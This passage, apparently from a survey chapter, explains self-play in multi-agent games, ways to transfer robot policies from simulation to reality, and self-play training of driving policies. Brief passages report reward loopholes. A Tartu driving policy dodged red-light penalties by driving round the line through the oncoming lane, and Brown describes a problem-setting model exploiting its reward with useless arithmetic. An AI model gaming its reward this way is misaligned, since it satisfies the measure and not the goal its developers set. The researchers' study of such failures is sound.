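A varied pool can also affect whether agents cooperate at all. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. In a single round, a player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they cooperate than if they both defect. Unlike in a common-payoff game, each player can gain at the other's expense.

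Weis and colleagues trained sequence models, networks that read the history of a game so far and predict what comes next, as language models do with text. Each game lasted 100 rounds. The agents played half their games against other learners and half against fixed strategies chosen at random, without being told which kind of opponent they faced, and they learned to cooperate. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies, or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents learned to defect.

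Weis and colleagues explain this as a series of steps, each of which they tested separately. Facing many strategies teaches an agent to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it. That makes the agent vulnerable to *extortion*, in which the opponent rewards it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. When two agents that have learned extortion meet, each pushes the other to cooperate, and both end up cooperating more. An agent that already knows whom it is facing doesn't need to adapt during the game, so this process never starts. The experiment used small networks and no people, so it doesn't show whether such agents would cooperate with a human partner.

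### Noam Brown's argument

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, helped build superhuman poker programs and then both Diplomacy agents. He also worked on their successor, Cicero, which negotiated with people in English and ranked in the top 10% of human players. In a June 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Brown argued against expecting self-play to do for language models what it did for Go.

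AlphaGo learned from human games and then gained strength by searching ahead, much as language models learn from human text and then improve by reasoning for longer. Self-play then took Go programs far beyond human ability, but Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so developers want the minimax policy. Outside such games, Brown said, minimax is "actually not a useful policy anymore". Brown first approached Diplomacy like poker, but found that an agent has to adapt to the other players, as someone would switch to French at a table where everyone is speaking it.

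Brown's other example concerns the difficulty of deciding what to reward, rather than conventions. Suppose one model earns reward for setting mathematics problems that a second model can't solve. This is a zero-sum game, but the first model can win by asking for products of 30-digit numbers, which are hard to calculate and teach the second model little of interest. Brown said that Tim Rocktäschel, who led research on open-ended learning at Google DeepMind, had made a similar point in a talk. Brown concluded that self-play would be harder to use outside two-player zero-sum games, but not that it could never work there.

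*Cross-Environment Cooperation*, published two months before the interview, answers part of this argument by showing that self-play can prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners if its environments vary enough. But everyone accepts the score in Overcooked, so the result doesn't help decide what to reward in mathematics. *SPIRAL* trains a language model against itself in zero-sum games with clear rewards, such as tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker, to test whether the reasoning it learns carries over to mathematics.

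Brown used to think that programs needed a separate, explicit model of the other players, but is now more optimistic and expects language models to develop an understanding of others as they become more capable. They also have an advantage over DORA, because they have already learned English and many other human conventions from text. The Diplomacy results suggest that they could lose some of these conventions during long self-play unless the training preserves them, for example with a penalty for drifting from human behaviour.

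## Varying the simulated world, and what it does for robots

A robot crossing an empty room has no opponent or partner, so engineers' measurements of the floor stay valid as the robot's policy improves. But engineers can't measure everything exactly, and the simulation lemma shows how small errors can add up over a long task. The two main approaches in robotics are to reduce these errors and to train a policy that works despite them.

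### Where a simulated robot differs from a real one

Aljalbout and colleagues sort the differences into dynamics, perception, actuation and system design. Dynamics covers how the robot and the objects around it move, and contact is particularly hard to simulate. When a finger presses on a cup, both surfaces deform slightly, friction changes with sliding speed, and the finger may stick, slip or lose contact. Most simulators use simpler models, such as rigid shapes that touch at single points, because they are quick to compute. A policy trained on these models may let a real cup slip. Cloth and cables are even harder to simulate. Few simulators model how a battery's voltage drops under load, which can make a real robot weakest just when it needs to move fastest.

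Perception errors come from the sensors. Many simulators add the same kind of random noise to every reading, but a real depth camera is less accurate at long range and loses data at the edges of objects. Actuation errors arise because motors, gears and hidden filters in the manufacturer's software delay or distort the policy's commands. The remaining errors come from system design, such as late messages or a safety system that stops the real arm at a virtual wall the simulator doesn't have.

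Sensors and delays can make a policy fail even when the simulation reproduces the rules of the task exactly. In *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues (2026) had an agent play Atari games on a separate computer, using a camera to see the screen and an emulated keyboard to press keys. When they moved an agent from the simulated games to this physical set-up, its performance fell by 1,160% of the human level. An agent trained on the physical set-up from the start reached about 49% of the human level after 10 million steps.

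Aljalbout and colleagues also list people under dynamics. Simulators usually give people fixed movements and simple reactions, which a policy can learn to exploit, and measuring floors and motors more accurately won't fix that.

### Measuring the real robot

In *system identification*, engineers record the real robot making test movements, then adjust the simulator until the simulated robot moves the same way. If θ stands for the simulator's settings, they look for the θ that minimizes

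Σₜ |simulated position at time t, given θ − real position at time t|².

*AdaDexTrack* (2026) sent wave-like commands of several speeds and sizes to the joints of a robotic hand. A search program then found the stiffness and damping values that best reproduced the recorded motion.

A simulator that matches a robot well on the movements used to tune it may not match it on others. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) checked its results on movements left out of the fitting. It estimated the delay and strength of eight groups of motors on a humanoid robot, the Booster K1. All three identification methods it compared predicted the new movements better than the untuned simulator did. It did not estimate properties such as the body's centre of mass, because the robot had only onboard sensors.

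No setting will help if the simulator has the wrong kind of equation. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes a way round this, which is to train a neural network g to correct the simulator's prediction f:

real next state ≈ f(state, action) + g(state, action).

Aljalbout and colleagues cite such corrections for the aerodynamic forces on a fast quadcopter and for a soft arm driven by air pressure. Like Kieto's imitation of a computer game, they may be badly wrong in situations very different from those recorded.

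Engineers can also change the robot to suit the simulator. AdaDexTrack used high-friction tape on the hand's fingertips and on the object, because more grip led to fewer failures. Slow movements and motors that respond consistently also help. These changes make a small part of the world predictable in the sense used earlier.

### Domain randomization

Measurement always leaves some uncertainty, and a robot will meet floors and loads that nobody measured. Domain randomization deals with this by drawing new simulator settings ξ for every practice run. If *S*_ξ(π) is the score of policy π under settings ξ, training looks for the policy with the best average:

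max over π of E[*S*_ξ(π)], with ξ drawn at random from a chosen range.

*Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) gives typical ranges for a four-legged robot.

| Setting | Range |
|---|---|
| Friction | 70% to 130% of the standard value |
| Motor strength | 90% to 110% of the standard value |
| Extra load | 0 to 5 kg |
| Delay | 0 to 15 milliseconds |
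| Sudden push | up to 1 m/s in either direction |
| Gravity | 9.41 to 10.21 m/s² |

Gravity varies far less than this over the Earth's surface. Randomizing it presumably stands in for other errors in the forces on the robot.

Which settings to randomize depends on the machine. *HuMBLE* (2026) randomized joint friction for the humanoid Atlas because the linkage in its ankle tends to stick. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) found no clear benefit from randomizing how strongly the motors respond, either in simulation or on the real bicycle. The bicycle team also had to correct how its software chose friction values. Friction between two surfaces is at least as high at rest as when they slide, but the software drew the two values separately and lowered the sliding value whenever it was too high, which made the two exactly equal on too many surfaces. The team fixed this by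 drawing the sliding value first and then choosing a resting value at least as high.

Some projects widen the ranges automatically. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) multiplies every range by a number that starts at 0 and can rise to 1. The number goes up by 0.01 when the robot completes a run without falling and keeps its average speed error below 0.4 m/s, and down by 0.01 otherwise, so the robot learns to walk in the simplest conditions first. If it can't master the full range, the difficulty settles at about the level where it succeeds half the time.

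### When randomization should work

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out when this method can be trusted. They assume the real world matches an unknown one of M simulators, and ask how far the resulting policy falls short of the best possible real-world policy over a task of H steps.

Suppose some policy falls short by at most C points in each of M simulators. Randomization picks the policy with the best average score, so that policy's average shortfall is also at most C, and its shortfalls across all M simulators add up to at most MC. None of them can be negative, so the shortfall in the simulator that matches reality is also at most MC. With 100 simulators and C = 5, the limit is 500 points. That is half the maximum score in a task of 1,000 one-point steps, but only 5% in a task of 10,000.

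The argument is useful only if C stays small as the task gets longer, which requires memory. A policy that remembers what has happened can spend its first steps finding out which simulator it seems to be in, then do whatever works best there. If the simulators are clearly different, C hardly grows with H. If some are almost indistinguishable, Chen and colleagues prove a limit on the shortfall of the order of

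D·√(M³·H·log(MH)),

where D is a limit on how long it takes, on average, to get from any state to any other. The loss per step still shrinks, and roughly halves when the task is four times as long. The guarantee fails if some mistakes are permanent, because a robot can't test whether a ledge is slippery and then carry on after falling off.

Aljalbout and colleagues describe a practical version of this kind of memory, called rapid motor adaptation. A network estimates the current conditions from the robot's recent experience, and the policy adjusts the robot's movements to suit those conditions.

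A setting such as friction can take any value in a range, so training in practice has infinitely many possible simulators. The main term of the limit is then divided by p, the chance of drawing a simulator close to the real world. Doubling the ranges of ten independent settings makes p about 1,000 times smaller. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) makes the same point and concludes that developers need strong prior knowledge to choose the ranges. These are worst-case limits, and real policies may do much better if only a few of the settings matter.

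Real data can supply some of that knowledge. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, study a method that fits the distribution of simulator settings to recordings from the real system before training starts. They prove that the distribution narrows towards the true settings with more recordings, provided the simulator can match reality and the data are sufficient to distinguish the true settings from all others.

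### Why a wide range makes a robot timid

Suppose a robot without memory can take long or short strides. On a floor with good grip, long strides earn 100 points and short ones 60. On a slippery floor, long strides earn nothing and short ones 50. If half the simulated floors are slippery, long strides average 50 points and short ones 55, so training produces a robot that always takes short strides. On a real floor with good grip, it earns 40 points less than it would with long strides. If only a fifth of the simulated floors are slippery, long strides average 80 points and short ones 58, so training favors long strides. A robot with memory could take a few short steps, detect whether its feet slip, and then choose its stride to suit the floor.

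*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained across very different conditions may favour actions that are safe in all of them, and so behave cautiously even on a robot that matches the standard model. It recommends measuring the important properties first and randomizing only what remains uncertain. AdaDexTrack took a similar approach, with small ranges for the measured hand and large ones for the objects it would handle.

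Other projects adjust the training instead. HuMBLE kept the simulated ground flat for the first half of training so the robot could learn a natural gait before it walked on rough terrain. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) used the desired gait in the simulator to guide a policy as it trained under randomization. The resulting robots followed speed commands more accurately in both simulation and reality.

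### Errors that no setting covers

Randomizing a simulator's settings can only produce worlds that its equations allow. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) tried to get past this limit in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, using TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 180 cm tall and weighs about 100 kg. In each perturbed practice run, a small neural network with random weights took the robot's state as input and added forces to the robot's joints. These forces could imitate effects that the simulator has no setting for, such as springy joints.

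They compared this method with ordinary randomization and with random forces that ignored the robot's state. In one simulated test, they added springs to the joints and told the robot to walk at 0.8 m/s. Policies trained with ordinary randomization averaged 0.00 m/s, those trained with the random forces averaged 0.06 m/s, and those trained with the neural-network forces averaged 0.36 m/s.

All three methods worked about equally well on the real laboratory floor, which was uneven and slippery. Cha and colleagues then sent the robot across a gym mat 6 cm thick. It fell with every policy trained with ordinary randomization and with some trained with random forces, but it crossed with every policy trained with the new method. The test involved only one robot and one mat. Still, a developer who had tested only on the laboratory floor would have had little reason to choose one method over another.

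### Rebuilding rooms in simulation

Many recent projects train robots to walk or drive to an object and then handle it. Because the robots rely on cameras, the simulator has to match the real world's appearance as well as its physics. *Real-to-sim-to-real* training rebuilds a real place in simulation, trains a policy there, and then transfers the policy to the real robot.

In *Zero-HLM*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt rooms in simulation from smartphone pictures. One model reproduced how a room looked, while an AI agent built a second version with solid furniture and working hinges and aligned the two by comparing them from the same viewpoints. People then steered a simulated humanoid through 15 demonstrations of each of three tasks. A program turned these 45 demonstrations into 4,800 by adapting them to new positions, running them in the simulator and keeping the successful ones.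 If the simulated robot stopped slightly off its mark, the program could shift the furniture to match, which would be impractical in a real kitchen.

The resulting policy completed 66.7% of full tasks on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, 20 percentage points more than the same model trained on real demonstrations. Yang and colleagues report that real-world success across five kinds of changed conditions rose from 23% to 69%, with no additional real demonstrations.

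In *SimVLA*, Baik and Lee (2026) generated kitchens at random instead of copying real ones. They produced about 200,000 recordings (2,778 hours) of simulated robots, trained a policy on them, and tested it on tasks such as putting a mug in a sink. It completed an average of 54.4% of the steps in these tasks, more than a policy tuned on 50 real demonstrations per task. A policy tuned on 200 real demonstrations reached 67.8% in the practice kitchen where they were recorded, but only 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home. The simulation-trained policy's score did not drop this sharply between the three places.

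Data from the real kitchen was also limited, because it covered only one kitchen. The demonstrations showed the drawer from much the same angle each time, so a small error could leave the robot in a position it had never practised. Simulation was less exact but covered far more positions.

In *FetchMan*, Rayyan, Li and colleagues (2026) used about 150,000 simulated scenes to train a G1 robot to walk to a bowl and pick it up. The policy first imitated a scripted controller and then improved by reinforcement learning. They also changed the imitation-only version's network for processing camera images and the form of its arm commands.

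| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 67% | 57% | 10 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 83% | 73% | 10 |
| Imitation with a different image network | 42% | 0% | 42 |
| Imitation with absolute arm positions | 45% | 0% | 45 |

Policies that did better in simulation also tended to do better in reality, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two success rates. But the gap between the rates ranged from 10 to 45 percentage points, so a policy's success in simulation did not show how well it would do in reality. The real tests were small, with 30 attempts for each of the first two policies and 10 for each of the others, so a gap of 10 points is only slightly larger than its standard error.

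Companies are trying to make this process routine. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes turning one real task into thousands of simulated variations. To check a reconstruction, the company had a real robot and its simulated copy pack a box using the same fixed sequence of actions, and it reports that the objects' movements closely matched. World Labs also says its simulations predict which policies will do better on real hardware.

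### An opponent that pushes the robot

Random draws may rarely produce the particular push that topples a robot. *Robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, which Lerrel Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains a second policy μ to find such pushes. The robot's policy π earns the usual reward and μ earns its negative, so the objective is

max over π of [min over μ of *S*(π, μ)].

Pinto and colleagues trained policies to control simulated pendulums, hoppers and walkers while an opponent pushed on the machines. The policy and the opponent play a zero-sum game, so a policy that reaches a given score against the most damaging pushes will score at least as well against any others within the same limits, as long as the rest of the simulator is right. Training alternates between the two players. The resulting policies coped better with changes in mass and friction than policies trained without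 an opponent.

The limits on μ matter because an opponent with unlimited strength could pin the robot to the ground, where every action would score zero and the robot would learn nothing. Even random forces can be too strong. Cha and colleagues capped theirs and left half of the simulated robots undisturbed, which they say was necessary for learning a proper gait.

Worst-case training can also make a robot more cautious than randomization does. In the two-floor example, the worst result is 0 for long strides and 50 for short ones, so the robot would take short strides even if only one floor in a thousand were slippery. Real floors don't respond to a robot's weaknesses, so the extra caution may not help much.

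### PAIRED

The same problem arises when the second policy designs whole environments. In *PAIRED*, Jaques and Dennis (2021) describe agents that learn to find a goal in a maze. Randomly placed walls rarely form rooms, and an agent trained among them failed to find the goal in a simple layout of four rooms. An adversary rewarded whenever the agent fails can wall off the goal, which is easier than designing a useful maze.

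PAIRED adds a third agent, the *antagonist*, which tries the same maze as the original agent, the *protagonist*. If θ is the layout of the maze, the adversary looks for

max over θ of [*S*_θ(antagonist) − *S*_θ(protagonist)].

The difference is the protagonist's regret, measured here against another agent's result in the same maze, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. The table shows how the two kinds of adversary would value four mazes. The scores are invented, and faster solutions earn more.

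| Maze | Protagonist's score | Antagonist's score | Reward for a worst-case adversary | Reward for PAIRED's adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already solved | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Short, not yet solved | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Long, not yet solved | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, the worst-case adversary gets the same reward for any maze the protagonist can't solve. Once the protagonist learns the solvable mazes, only impossible ones still give the adversary its best reward. PAIRED's adversary gets no reward for an impossible maze. Its reward is highest for the easiest maze that the protagonist can't yet solve, so once the protagonist learns that maze, the adversary has to find a slightly harder one.

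Jaques and Dennis connect the three methods to rules from decision theory. Randomization treats every possibility as equally likely, a worst-case adversary leads to the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, and PAIRED leads to the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

In tests, PAIRED's mazes became steadily longer but stayed solvable. Only agents trained with PAIRED reached the goal in the two hardest unfamiliar mazes, and they did so only occasionally. An improved version of PAIRED designed practice web pages with more and more elements. Agents trained on these pages succeeded in 75% of standard web tasks, about four times the rate of the best competing method.

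The antagonist is also still learning, so the adversary gets no reward for a solvable maze that both agents fail. The adversary can only arrange what the simulator contains, so it might find the worst friction within a range but could not add a gym mat that the simulator lacks.

### Drone racing

Drone racing adds an opponent to a world of known physics, but that opponent is mostly racing the clock on the same track. Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, raced three human champions in 2022 and won 15 of 25 races. It had trained in simulation, and its developers used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's errors in movement and perception. In April 2025, a single-camera drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions at a competition in Abu Dhabi.

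Swift's policy did not take the other drone into account and flew as fast as it could whether it was ahead or behind, while a human pilot with a comfortable lead could slow down to avoid a crash. The humans had a week to practise on the track, but they flew by remote video and could not feel the drone's motion, which Swift measured with an onboard sensor. Swift also reacted several times faster. Its wins are therefore strong evidence that a policy can carry over from simulated to real flight, but they give little indication of how it would handle a rival who tried to block it.

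### Table tennis

Although table tennis players respond to each other on every shot, an opponent affects the robot's task almost entirely through the ball, whose flight and bounce follow fixed laws. A robot that could return every ball a human could hit would not need to predict which one was coming. Varying the simulation can therefore prepare a robot for an opponent's choices too, if the variation covers the shots the opponent might use.

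Sony AI's robot Ace learned table tennis through reinforcement learning in simulation, then played the physical game. In its first official matches, in April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against high-level players who had each been active for over ten years and trained about 20 hours a week, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. It lost both of its matches against professionals but took one game, according to Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players*. In December 2025, it won one of two matches against professionals.

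Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that Ace beat seven ranked professionals between February and April 2026 under official competition rules, including Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world. This count is not a win rate, but it is a large advance on a year earlier, when Ace lost to both professionals it played.

Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read* reports that an elite player who beat Ace had noticed that it struggled with balls without spin. These balls obey the same physics as any others, so the developers could add more of them to training. Professionals who played Ace every week might find more weaknesses, as researchers did with KataGo, but a few matches each give players little time to do so.

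### Dogfights

An opponent has more freedom in aerial combat, where each pilot manoeuvres to get behind the other. In August 2020, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest between AI programs in a simulator. The winner, from the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot five fights to none.

The conditions favoured the program. It received the exact position and speed of both aircraft, which a real pilot has to judge by eye and from instruments. It also relied on head-on gun attacks that the Air Force forbids in training because of the risk of collision. The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset and could not feel the aircraft turn.

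DARPA and the Air Force then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified to fly under experimental software. AI programs first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other. The programs had to follow the safety rules for human training flights. Pilots aboard the X-62A could take control at any time but never had to. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software as it learned how the programs behaved in the air.

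DARPA did not disclose who had won the dogfights when it announced them in April 2024. The flights showed that programs trained in simulation could safely fly a real fighter close to another aircraft, but not that they could beat a pilot who had studied them. In the 2020 contest, the human pilot had only five fights to learn the program's habits. He changed tactics in the last one and survived longer, but still lost.

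## Roads, factories and other places arranged to be predictable

A developer can also narrow the sim-to-real gap by changing the real environment until a simple simulator describes it well. The high-friction tape on AdaDexTrack's robot hand is a small example, and factories and road networks are much larger ones.

### Enveloping

The philosopher Floridi (2013) calls this *enveloping*. In robotics, an envelope is the space that a robot can reach. Floridi uses the word more widely, for surroundings that people have adapted to what a machine can do, such as the inside of a dishwasher. A robot washing up at a sink would have to find a plate under the foam, hold it without dropping it and judge when it was clean. A dishwasher does none of this, because it is a closed box with racks that hold the dishes in front of water jets. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, which opens a discussion of Floridi's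 later work, uses the same example to explain how a machine can complete a complex task without intelligence. Floridi argues that enveloping once stopped at the machine's casing or the factory wall, but has since spread well beyond them.

In some warehouses, wheeled robots carry shelves across a fenced-off floor. Codes on the floor mark each position, and all the shelves have the same legs. The fence keeps people from walking across, which would be the hardest thing to simulate. On a factory line, painted marks and metal guides keep each part where the next machine needs it. A robotaxi company maps an area in detail and offers rides only there, although it can't fence off the streets.

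The simulation lemma helps explain why this works. A flat floor and identical shelves reduce the one-step error e, and an envelope can also shorten the task. With e = 0.01 and g = 0.99, or about 100 steps, the usual bound for a fixed policy was 99 points out of 100. With g = 0.9, or about ten steps, the highest possible score is 10 and the bound is 0.9 × 0.01/0.1² = 0.9 points, or 9% of the maximum. An engineer who splits a long job into ten-step segments can therefore get a useful guarantee with a simulator that was too inaccurate to give almost any guarantee for the whole job. But something, perhaps a clamp, has to return the part to a known position after every segment, even a failed one.

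### The Mercedes-Benz trial

In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest model for controlling robots. DeepMind had tested it with Mercedes-Benz and the robot maker Apptronik on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Apptronik's humanoid Apollo 2 took metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed, succeeding 96% of the time.

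The robot's job, the kind of part, the bins and the trays stayed the same. The brackets lay loose, so the robot had to find and grasp each one in a new position, and the required order depended on the vehicle. These variations are easier to simulate than a crowd or a rival, and nobody on the line gained if the robot dropped a bracket. The brackets also stayed still while the robot worked out what to do. This helped because, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, the model runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands.

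Simulation was only part of the preparation. DeepMind used its language model Gemini 4 Argon to generate thousands of simulations from a real scene. Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz accelerates the transformation of its production network* described how, in March 2025, Mercedes-Benz employees were already steering Apollo robots remotely to teach them production tasks. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that the models lost very little performance when they moved to the factory after a few weeks of extra training. The trial therefore supports combining simulation, real data and a well-arranged workplace, but it doesn't show how much each contributed.

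Infobae does not report how many attempts the robot made in the trial, or whether the 96% refers to brackets or whole trays. If it refers to brackets and the errors are independent, the robot would fill a ten-bracket tray without a mistake about two times in three. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that eliminating the remaining 4% of errors would be difficult. UA.News also reports that Parada thinks developers have to choose between the greatest accuracy in specific situations and the ability to do many different tasks. Narrowing the range of conditions makes high accuracy easier to achieve, but gives the robot less practice at anything outside that range.

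### Where the rules of the road run out

Traffic engineers made roads more predictable for human drivers long before robotaxis existed, but signals and lanes don't settle every interaction between drivers. Two drivers who meet on a street narrowed by parked cars still have to decide who will pull in, and someone joining a busy motorway depends on another driver to leave a gap.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes driving as a mixed-motive game, in which each driver wants to arrive soon but all need shared habits to avoid crashing. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) notes that self-play has succeeded mostly in variants of zero-sum games, and that driving probably isn't one. The minimax theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a car trained with copies of itself to be safe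 among people. Even so, self-play has done surprisingly well in driving simulators.

### Gigaflow

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy at Apple without recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 small worlds at once on eight graphics processors, with up to 150 road users in each. The researchers stretched, skewed and flipped eight synthetic maps, totalling 136 km of road, to make 128 variants. One neural network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days. At the paper's estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run cost less than $8,000.

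Each road user earned rewards for reaching its destinations and lost points for collisions, leaving the road, running red lights and uncomfortable braking. The researchers weighted these rewards and penalties at random for each road user. A driver with a small penalty for red lights would often run them, and a few drivers would go against the traffic. The network received the weights of the vehicle it was controlling but not those of the others, so it had to drive without knowing the priorities of the road users around it.

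The researchers also added worse drivers. Up to 5% of agents occasionally received no information about other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at arbitrary moments. The simulator switched off all the traffic lights in a fifth of episodes. It also limited red lights to ten seconds, because training discounted future rewards and a long wait might have made running the light worth the penalty. The trained cars still coped with the longer lights they sometimes met in tests.

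Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three outside benchmarks, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, without further training. It beat the best previous program on each, including programs built for that benchmark alone. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers judged that none was the policy's fault. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. They attributed five of these to the policy and nearly all the rest to other simulated cars or to scenarios that began with vehicles overlapping.

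In a separate long test, the policy averaged 3 million km between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police, but the two figures aren't comparable. Every other road user in the test was a copy of the same policy, with its rewards set to favour safety. The Hanabi agents also played very well with copies of themselves.

The work took place entirely in simulation, and no person responded to the policy. The nuPlan and Waymax scenarios started from recordings of real traffic, but the Intelligent Driver Model then controlled the other cars. This formula sets each car's speed mainly from its distance to whatever is ahead. The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so the tests left out most of the difficulty of interpreting camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) has since extended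 self-play to simulated camera views.

### Right of way in Tartu

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to build a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu, where they hope to run it on a real car. They trained on a detailed map of the city, using networks about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and far less simulated driving. On one set of CARLA routes, their two models scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for Gigaflow.

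The researchers tested right of way in 63 scenarios where one car approached a junction on a main road and another approached on a side road with a give-way line. Copies of the policy controlled both cars. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scenario. The policy had learned to share a junction without learning the rule that people use there.

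This is the same problem as in the lever game, but a mismatch has more serious consequences. A human on the main road expects the other car to wait. An absence of collisions between copies of a policy is therefore poor evidence that it has learned right of way. Self-play may still be able to teach right of way, since this policy had earned no reward for obeying the lines.

The rewards also left loopholes. Each simulated traffic light was a coloured line across the lane entering a junction, and the policy lost points for crossing it on red. The policy sometimes drove round the end of the line, through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA's definition of a violation also included cars that had crossed the line before the light changed but had not yet fully entered the junction.

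In some CARLA tests, the policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met another car coming the other way. Both cars braked, and neither moved out of the way. Sisask and colleagues say the policy scored lower partly because it relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. They conclude that its collision rates are too high for real roads.

Self-play may not be necessary for good results in these simulators. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained as the only learner in mixed traffic with versions that also controlled up to ten of the surrounding vehicles, and found no consistent advantage from self-play.

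### Replayed traffic and traffic that reacts

A simulator can reproduce human driving by replaying recordings. Each simulated car follows the path of a real one, so its movements are realistic as long as the tested car does what the original driver did. If the tested car does something else, the other cars stay on their recorded paths and don't react to it.

Suppose a tested car slows to 10 metres per second for a pedestrian, and the recorded car 20 metres behind is doing 15. A real driver would brake, but the replayed car keeps its recorded speed, closes the gap at 5 metres per second and hits the tested car four seconds later. The simulator then penalizes a sensible decision. Replay can also hide mistakes. If the original driver pushed into a queue and the car behind braked to make room, that car will brake at the same moment in the replay, even if the tested car has given no sign that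 it will merge. A policy trained this way might learn to rely on gaps that other drivers would open only for a more assertive driver.

Cornelisse and colleagues deal with the first problem by counting at-fault collisions separately, so they don't blame a policy when a replayed car hits it from behind. This makes the score fairer, but it can't show how the other driver would have responded.

| Simulated traffic | Does it react to the tested car? | Main weakness |
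|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | No | Other cars may hit a car that departs from the recording |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Yes, mostly by changing speed | Little negotiation |
| Models that imitate recorded drivers | Yes | Unreliable in situations missing from the recordings |
| Self-play | Yes | Habits may differ from people's |

Some researchers combine the last two kinds. *SPACeR* (2025) trains cars by self-play and rewards them for driving in ways to which a large model of recorded traffic assigns high probability. Cornelisse and colleagues use much less human data. They first train a small network to imitate recorded drivers, then train another policy by self-play and penalize it for deviating from the first, much as Diplodocus was trained for Diplomacy. The rest of the reward is one point for reaching the destination and minus one for a collision or leaving the road.

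Adding 30 minutes of human driving to about 60 years of simulated driving reduced at-fault collisions in replayed traffic from 2.1% of test scenarios to 0.7%. An imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings had a rate of 1.6%. With the human data, however, the car left the road in 1.4% of scenarios, up from 0.6%, and the share it completed without either kind of accident stayed at about 97%.

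The result supports the Diplomacy researchers' view that a little human data can keep self-play close to human conventions. However, the "human" drivers in this test were recordings. Even a good model of recorded drivers reproduces how people drive around other human drivers, and people may treat a driverless car differently once they know how it behaves.

### The Waymo World Model

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has a very large simulator and a large fleet on public roads. In February 2026, it introduced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). Genie 3 was trained on a vast collection of videos and generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Waymo adapted it to produce both camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses.

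Engineers using Waymo's simulation model can change the weather or the time of day with a written instruction. They can also rearrange the road, set the traffic lights, and choose where other road users are and how they behave. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a lorry blocking the road and an elephant. The model can turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

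These abilities are most convincing for rare events that don't depend on the car's policy, such as a tornado, which a fleet could drive for decades without encountering. Waymo also describes using the model to test whether a car that gave way could safely have driven more confidently. That depends on how the other driver would have responded, which no recording shows. The model has to generate a plausible response, which may be wrong even if every image looks real.

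Waymo's announcement gives no benchmark results for the model. A useful benchmark would compare how often simulated and real drivers give way in the same situations, or check whether a policy's score in the generated scenes predicts its score on the road.

### The record on real roads

Waymo's road record is much stronger evidence than any simulator score. Its June safety analysis (Waymo, 2026) covers more than 220 million miles without a human driver, up to the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, the company's cars had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that caused any reported injury, regardless of who was at fault.

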